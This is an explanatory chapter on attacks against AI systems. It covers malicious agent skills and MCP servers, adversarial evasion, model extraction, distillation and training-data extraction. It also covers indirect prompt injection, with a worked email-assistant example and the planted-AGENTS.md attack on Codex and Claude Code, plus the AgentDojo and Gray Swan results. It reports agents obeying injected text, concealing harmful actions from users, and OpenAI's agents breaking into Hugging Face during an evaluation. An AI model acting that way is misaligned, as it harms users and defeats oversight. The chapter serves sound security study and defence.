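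A skill can also change after someone has checked it. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), the security company Noma argues that skills resist such changes because they are usually static files that the user has to update by hand. In a June 2026 test, the security company AIR got around this by publishing a harmless skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes how the skill passed review and got into popular marketplaces before AIR replaced the content at the address. AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached 26,000 agents, a number that Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attributes to the company alone. The method doesn't depend on that number, because a scanner that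 reads only the skill's files can't detect later changes to the linked content.

Criminals have succeeded with simpler methods. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports on a campaign that copies well-known Claude Code skills, adds words such as "improved" to their names and installs a password stealer on Windows. The copies mostly work as users expect. By 26 November 2026, AIR had counted 487 public repositories with the malware, and one infected skill still in a public directory had passed checks by three automated services.

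### The OX study of 542,207 components

OX Security, which also sells security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and published the results in November. The components came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives these figures for the ones that OX flagged as suspicious:

| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Agent skills |
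|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Of the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. Percentages like this describe only flagged components, so a security team can use them to decide what to look for, but not to estimate the chance that a particular server or skill is malicious.

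OX concludes that attackers increasingly need no malicious code, since the agent already has the permissions they want. The zero in the table is weaker support for this than it seems, because it covers only code that runs on installation or import, and a script inside a skill can run later, when the agent calls it. The skills that VirusTotal found in February contained plenty of conventional malware.

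OX reports that 67% of the MCP servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where no outsider can check the code, and that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Comparing a new version with an older, clean one could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases, but it would not have helped with those servers. Marketplaces may not catch them either. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* describes an earlier test in which 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious MCP server without review.

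### The machines that run the model

A company that runs a model on its own hardware also has to secure the server. Ollama, a popular program for running models, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on and doesn't ask for a password. If an administrator changes one setting so that colleagues can connect, the server may become reachable from the whole internet. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. Anyone who finds one can use the owner's computing power for free. Nearly half were set up for tool calls, so a stranger might also be able to make the model act on other systems.

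Large installations use serving frameworks, programs that divide a model among several processors and handle requests from many users. In November 2025, Oligo Security described a flaw it had first found in Meta's Llama Stack. One part of the program loaded network messages with pickle, so anyone who could reach that part could send it a message that ran code, as a malicious model file does. Oligo found the same flaw in other frameworks, including vLLM and SGLang. It had spread partly because the frameworks' developers copied code from one another. Meta fixed Llama Stack by switching to JSON, a text format that can't call functions.

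An attacker with a stolen API key can use an AI service without breaking into a server. The thief's queries are charged to the key's owner, and the key may also give access to stored files or conversations. In one documented case, TeamPCP stole AI service credentials. Charges can grow quickly. In an accident that Mandiant investigated, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

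A thief may also want the model's parameters, or weights. With a copy of the file, they can run the model without the owner's restrictions and study it with full access to its internals. In June 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk, but Infosecurity Magazine treats the attack as alleged. In a confirmed case from January 2024, a compressed copy of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with authorized early access had leaked it. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 describes how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation the month before, which is evidence that model hosts are targets too.

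Servers can leak information without a break-in through side channels, which are unintended signals, such as the time a computation takes, that let an observer infer something secret. Many providers store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. If processing one token takes time c, a prompt of n tokens whose first m are in this cache takes roughly c(n − m) before the answer starts. When customers share a cache, one of them can infer from an unusually quick response that someone else has recently sent the same opening text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detected such sharing between customers at seven providers. The attacker has to guess the text first, so the method is better for checking a guess than for reading an unknown prompt. Giving every customer a separate cache prevents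 this leak, but the provider then has to repeat some computation.

Shared hardware can leak data more directly. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips didn't clear a small area of fast memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user of the same machine. The attacker had to be able to run a program on that machine, which on a shared server may require only an ordinary account.

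## Attacks through queries to the model

An attacker with no access to the training data, the model file or the server can still send inputs to a model and study the outputs. That is enough to make some models misclassify their inputs, to copy part of a model or reproduce much of its ability, to recover text it was trained on, or to run up its owner's bills.

### Evasion

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is doing this by hand. Researchers usually state it as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input and y its correct label, with θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, as before. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

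choose δ to maximise L(θ; x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here δ is the change to the input, and ε limits how much any single number in the input can change. In a photograph, those numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, and a small ε keeps the change too faint for a person to notice. Real attackers don't have to respect this limit; a spammer, for example, only needs a message that people can still read.

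An attacker who knows the parameters can compute the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input number rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014, uses it to take a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ; x, y)).

The attack moves every input number up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

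In the simplest case, a linear filter multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and labels a message as spam if the total is above zero. Suppose each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain message scores 0.5. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so all 1,000 changes lower it by 0.6. The new score is −0.1, and the filter lets the message through.

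Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.0006 × √1,000, or 0.02, and the message would still count as spam. A model can therefore be robust to noise and still be easy to attack. Neural networks aren't linear, but many are close enough to linear over short distances that the same method works. A small colour photograph gives the attacker about 150,000 numbers to change.

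An outsider can't compute the gradient of a model whose parameters are secret, but can use a transfer attack. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records its labels and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to alter inputs and sends them to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that a commercially hosted classifier of handwritten digits mislabelled 84% of the images they had prepared in this way. Classifying digits is an easy task, and transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. If the service returns scores along with labels, the attacker can also estimate the target's gradient directly by changing one input number at a time and watching the score, but this takes many more queries.

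Attacks on cameras are harder because the attacker can't set the pixels directly. A sticker has to work at various distances, angles and light levels, so researchers usually maximise the average loss over many simulated views. Vassilev and colleagues mention cases in which altered images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab staged one such case by putting small stickers on the road. A Tesla's Autopilot software mistook them for a lane marking and steered towards the opposite lane. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time, so the danger depends partly on how closely the driver is watching.

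The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. In the notation above, the developer chooses θ to minimise the average of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause. This makes training much slower and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. It protects mainly against the kinds of change that the developer included.

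Generative models have a related weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

### Recovering a model's final layer

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or abilities from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary API to recover the exact size and the parameters of one layer of commercial models.

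For a prompt p, the inner layers of a language model compute a list of h numbers, g(p). The number h is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p).

Software then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

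The attacker sends n random prompts and arranges the n lists of scores as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden lists. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its columns point. W has only h columns, and every column of Q is a weighted sum of them, so the rank of Q can't exceed h.

A toy model with three tokens and a width of two shows why. Each list of three scores is a mixture of the same two columns, so all the lists lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Two lists are normally enough to determine the plane, and later lists add no new dimension. In a real model, the rank of Q likewise rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, and then stops.

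Because computers round numbers, the lists never fit exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how far its columns spread in each independent direction, and looked for the sharpest drop. For Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the position of the drop matched the true width of 2,048 to within one. For GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768, they got 757, and further tests showed that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

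The same computation gives the attacker W · G, the final layer W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. No query can distinguish the original model from one with W · G as its final layer and G⁻¹ · g(p) as its hidden list, because both produce exactly the same scores.

Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Within one query, a token's log probability equals its score minus a constant that is the same for every token. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log probability and the bias from each token's log probability gave the difference between the two tokens' original scores. They repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary.

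Researchers extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) for $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for $12. Finding only the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting those models' final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do so. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the widths, and the researchers deleted what they had extracted.

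OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. Removing the bias setting would stop it, but programmers use that setting to control a model's output. A provider can forbid queries that combine the bias setting with log probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a provider could add fake dimensions to the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

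The practical damage was small, because the final layer is a minor part of a large model and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it, which are nonlinear. An attacker who wants all the parameters of a commercial model still has to steal the file. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) deals with copying entire models, but only those of a mathematically simpler class that includes the hidden Markov models used in early language software.

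### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A competitor may be able to copy a model's behaviour without its parameters, through distillation. A developer sends many questions x to a strong "teacher" model, collects its answers y and trains a "student" model to give the same answers. The student's parameters φ are chosen to minimise the average of −log q(y | x; φ), where q is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but most providers of commercial models forbid customers to use distillation to build a competing product.

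In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described Chinese companies reaching those models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

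Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its rules. It attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Single requests often looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

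In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. The numbers were larger again in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them:

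| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover periods too different for them to be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some exchanges.

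Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. If so, customers' data, in some cases including working passwords, went to another provider without their knowledge. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly ran a resale service through a shell company to collect them.

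The press coverage includes few replies from the accused companies. None of the three developers named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba hadn't answered the state-run Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's (2026) report on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

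In July, after the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman attributed China's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. Anthropic's September account contains none either. According to that account, Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, a different line of models, and the only developer named as having targeted Fable, Zhipu, gave up the attempt.

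The general accusation has better support than that particular one. Toner (2026), a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory listed the models each had targeted. But Anthropic hasn't published the logs behind its counts. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. Attribution is difficult in practice too, because one network of accounts can serve several customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

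The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model gained from them. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected were enough for significant gains, but it gives no figures. Kratsios himself argued in an April memo that distilled models rest on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Critics point out that American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work. Music publishers, for example, are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Anthropic says its copying was fair use.

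Banning accounts one at a time accomplishes little when a single reseller can run more than 20,000 of them. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation before it acts, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and has Claude show a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. These measures make distillation more expensive but can't prevent it entirely, because the answers customers pay for can also be used to train other models.

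### Recovering training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that a person's record was used reveals that the person has been diagnosed with it.

The attack works because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the loss on a record x and guesses that x was in the training data if L(θ; x) is below some threshold. This goes wrong on text that any model would find easy, such as a common proverb. A better version trains reference models, some with x and some without it, and compares how likely the observed loss is under each:

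Λ(x) = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x).

A high likelihood ratio Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. The attacker needs similar data, a lot of computing power and an API that returns probabilities.

Large language models are difficult targets because they are typically trained on each document only once or a few times, among billions of others. Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested the reference-model attack in 2025 on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the data, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.7 is too low to establish whether a particular document was used. Small models that a company fine-tunes repeatedly on a few thousand private records are more exposed.

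In training-data extraction, an attacker queries the model to recover training text they didn't already have. A model can reproduce a passage word for word if it gives each successive token a high enough probability. At 0.99 per token, it completes a 50-token passage about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 0.9 per token, it does so about 0.5% of the time, so an attacker would need roughly 200 attempts on average. Passages that occur many times in the training data are most likely to reach such probabilities, which is why developers remove duplicates.

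In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that an unusual, repetitive request made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and output training text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with personal contact details, for about $200. ChatGPT's assistant training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported getting long, nearly verbatim stretches of the first Harry Potter book from commercial models by asking them to continue the text. They recovered about 77% of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Many copies of a famous novel appear on the web, so these figures don't show that the same models would reproduce an email that appeared only once in their training data.

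Differential privacy is the one defence with a mathematical guarantee. The developer limits each record's influence during training and adds random noise, so that including or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Here ε measures privacy loss, not the limit on pixel changes. With ε = 1, a membership attack that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training set as members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the training records. The noise makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee for one record doesn't cover a secret that appears in many.

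Queries can also reveal the system prompt, which is in the context window whenever the model answers. If a developer puts a password in the system prompt, some user will probably extract it.

### Exhausting compute and budgets

Some queries take little effort to send but a lot of computation to answer. NIST's taxonomy lists attacks that use such queries as energy-latency attacks. A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For a prompt of n tokens, generating an answer of m tokens takes about nm + m²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length of a long answer can more than double the number of comparisons.

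In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a method for finding inputs, called sponge examples, that make a model use as much energy as possible. On language models, these inputs raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. One of them increased the response time of Microsoft's translation service from about a millisecond to six seconds. The attack required only measurements of the service's response time, not knowledge of its parameters.

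An attacker can run up a larger bill per request when a model reasons at length before it answers. Suppose a 20-token puzzle makes a model generate 20,000 tokens of reasoning, at $10 per million. Each puzzle then costs the owner 20 cents, and 100,000 of them cost $20,000. Limiting the number of requests does little to prevent this if each one can be so expensive, so the owner also has to limit tokens and spending per user.

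Agents can multiply the cost further, because one request may start a long series of model and tool calls. The accounting agent that Mandiant investigated got into its loop by accident, at more than $3 a call, but an attacker who found the right request could cause the same loop on purpose. For the office assistant, the company can set a maximum number of steps for each task and a daily budget for each employee, and have the orchestrator stop the task when it reaches either limit. Limits that are too low will cut off legitimate work, such as a search through years of supplier mail. If the whole company shared one budget, one attacker could use it up and leave everyone else without an assistant.

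## Attacks through text the model reads

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they come in content that the model reads for the user. Through indirect injection, a stranger can attack an AI office assistant by putting instructions in an email to an employee.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most people had assumed that a language model's attacker would be its user. But products such as Bing Chat had begun to fetch web pages and put them into the model's input. Greshake and colleagues argued that processing such text is like running a stranger's code. An attacker could publish malicious text where a search would find it, email it to someone whose mail an assistant processes, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The attacker could also use a short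 injection to make the model fetch a longer one.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's browser, and it followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. The paper also predicted worms, since an assistant that both reads and sends email could pass an injection on to the next inbox. The demonstrations were individual examples, so they showed that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

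### One email in the office assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant which of this morning's emails are urgent. One is from a supplier whose contract has to be signed by five o'clock, and another is a newsletter from a stranger.

1. The assistant fetches the unread mail, and the full text of the newsletter goes into the context window.
2. One paragraph of the newsletter looks like a notice from the mail system. It tells the assistant to mark the supplier's email as read and leave it out of the summary.
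3. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next output is a tool call to mark the supplier's email as read.
4. The orchestrator executes the call, because the employee has permission to mark their own mail as read.
5. The model writes a tidy summary of the other emails, and the employee misses the deadline.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used almost exactly this scenario in a public competition. They emphasise concealment of the attack. Users tend to see only the final answer, and few will read a long log of tool calls to check it. The stranger in this example would need to know about the supplier's email, but a vaguer instruction, such as "forward anything that mentions an invoice", requires less knowledge.

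### Where attackers put the text

A web page can hold instructions in comments and other code that a browser doesn't display. Shared documents can also contain hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues hid an instruction in an image, which matters more now that some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. An advertisement at the edge of the screen is part of such an agent's input. A tool's description can also contain injected instructions.

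Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including comments, documentation and bug reports. In July 2026, Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University generated 696 malicious variants of six issues (bug reports or requests) from two open-source projects. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for attacks aimed at AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents.

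Asking an agent to look for security problems can be risky. Researchers at the AI Now Institute built an attack on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, that worked while the agents were reviewing someone else's code. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (2026) reports that the researchers put instructions in the documentation and source files of a modified Python library, and the agents ran the attacker's program. The attack needed no plug-in or configuration file. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes an attack two months earlier by Mozilla's 0DIN team, which used a repository with no obvious malicious content. The repository's routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run a program that gave the attacker remote control.

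### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to follow their instructions first and the user's second, and to give no authority to text from web pages or emails. In training, the model sees conflicts between these sources and gets a reward for following the one that ranks higher. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which writes injections while the model learns to resist them and still finish its task.

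This training helps a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attacks' success rate fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. In tests where a user tried to override the developer's instructions, Astra followed the right source 99.99% of the time. But OpenAI trained and tested Astra with the same family of automated attacks, so it may do worse against unfamiliar ones.

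Training a model to resist these attacks can't guarantee that it will, because training reduces the model's average error on attacks the developer thought to include, and a real attacker can choose the wording after training is done. An outsider can also write text that looks as if it came from a more trusted source. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the most successful of 27 strategies was to imitate the model's own reasoning.

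Users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in outside text, for example when an employee asks it to complete the steps in a supplier's registration email. Ignoring all outside instructions would make this impossible, so the assistant has to judge which ones fit the task.

### AGENTS.md and the Downloads folder

Software developers put an AGENTS.md file in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, for example which tools to use. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. An agent is supposed to obey these files, so ranking instructions by source gives little protection when an attacker writes one. The security company Prompt Security points out that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model and does not separate documentation from privileged instructions.

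Vaughan (2026) notes in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* that the file's contents stay in the context window even when the orchestrator summarises a long session. He also reports that NVIDIA researchers found that a malicious software dependency can write the file. Backslash Security adds that a low-privileged agent could also write it after reading hostile text elsewhere.

In October 2026, the company Forever Security described how a website could plant a file containing malicious instructions for AI coding agents in a user's Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains the steps.

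1. A user, or an agent browsing on its own, visits a malicious page. The page saves an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder, which requires no click or permission.
2. Later, the user opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task. Codex follows AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
3. Codex changes its own settings and installs the malicious package that the file names.
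4. The new settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions run the attacker's command in every project.

Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex refuses a short request to install such a package, but it usually complied when the instructions were in a planted 13-kilobyte document that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

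Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers designed a different attack for it. In a CLAUDE.md file, they asked the agent to change a setting so that its requests would go to the attacker's server, which they described as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied about 50% of the time. Each request contained the user's login token, which the researchers captured and used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code during the same session. The 90% and 50% figures are not a fair comparison of the two products because the researchers asked each agent to do something different.

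All of those figures come from laboratory tests. Outside the laboratory, Forever found one such file on a customer's computer. It was aimed at Codex and named a package from a real criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's software stopped the installation. The file is good evidence that criminals have tried planting instruction files, but nobody knows how it got there, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has delivered one through a website.

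Forever says that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, though a security company's customers may not be typical. Its researchers advise against this, but they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. The developers still bear some responsibility, because they could refuse to treat Downloads as a project folder, or have the orchestrator block any change to the agent's settings until a person approves it.

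### AgentDojo

To measure susceptibility, researchers need a realistic task, a plausible place for the injection and a reliable way to tell whether the attack worked. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test with all three. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Across these four environments, an agent has 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. There are also 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment:

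40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

The injected text goes where an outsider could put it, such as the body of an email that the agent has to read for its task. After each run, an ordinary program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent money or an email as the injection instructed. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

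AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. All three are needed because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

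In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector was added. More capable models were often easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones followed the injection but then failed at the attacker's task. Those models are long out of date, but the test is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the test now has more than 900 task pairs.

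Testing against a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers learn to block those attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this and made it easy to add new attacks, but someone still has to invent them.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Dziemian and colleagues, many of them at the security company Gray Swan, ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes for attacking AI agents through text the agents read. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Programs checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

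The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound because participants, unlike a stranger who emails the office, could see the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. But the concealment rule lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only roughly half of those.

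Participants beat even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found only a few attacks that worked on it, but those attacks were unusually likely to work on other models. When the researchers tried 44 of them on the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an injection on one company's model and use it against another's.

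Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft and unwanted payments.

### Why low rates add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

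1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the result of one is evidence about the result of the next. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible to attack and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because attempts on the impossible half always fail. Sending one email to a hundred employees isn't a hundred independent attempts either, since wording that fails once will probably fail again. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts.

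Anthropic has published results for repeated attempts, which can be compared with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and a VentureBeat report gives those for Opus 4.6. The figures for the two newest models are in the Opus 5 system card, which is quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

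| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, same later benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

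The measured rates are all below the formula's, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. They are still many times the single-attempt rate, so a system card that gives only that rate leaves out much of the risk.

### What the 2026 system cards report

A model's vulnerability can depend on the setting. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attacks eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards outside the model lowered that rate to 57.1%. They made a proportionally larger difference in Anthropic's test of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, where they cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

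On the later Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded least often against Opus 5 of the models tested. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 0.21% can't be used to rank it against Opus 5, which had an almost identical single-attempt figure, because Astra's result comes from OpenAI's own test with different attacks. Some developers publish much less. VentureBeat compared developers' documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found no injection benchmark from Google.

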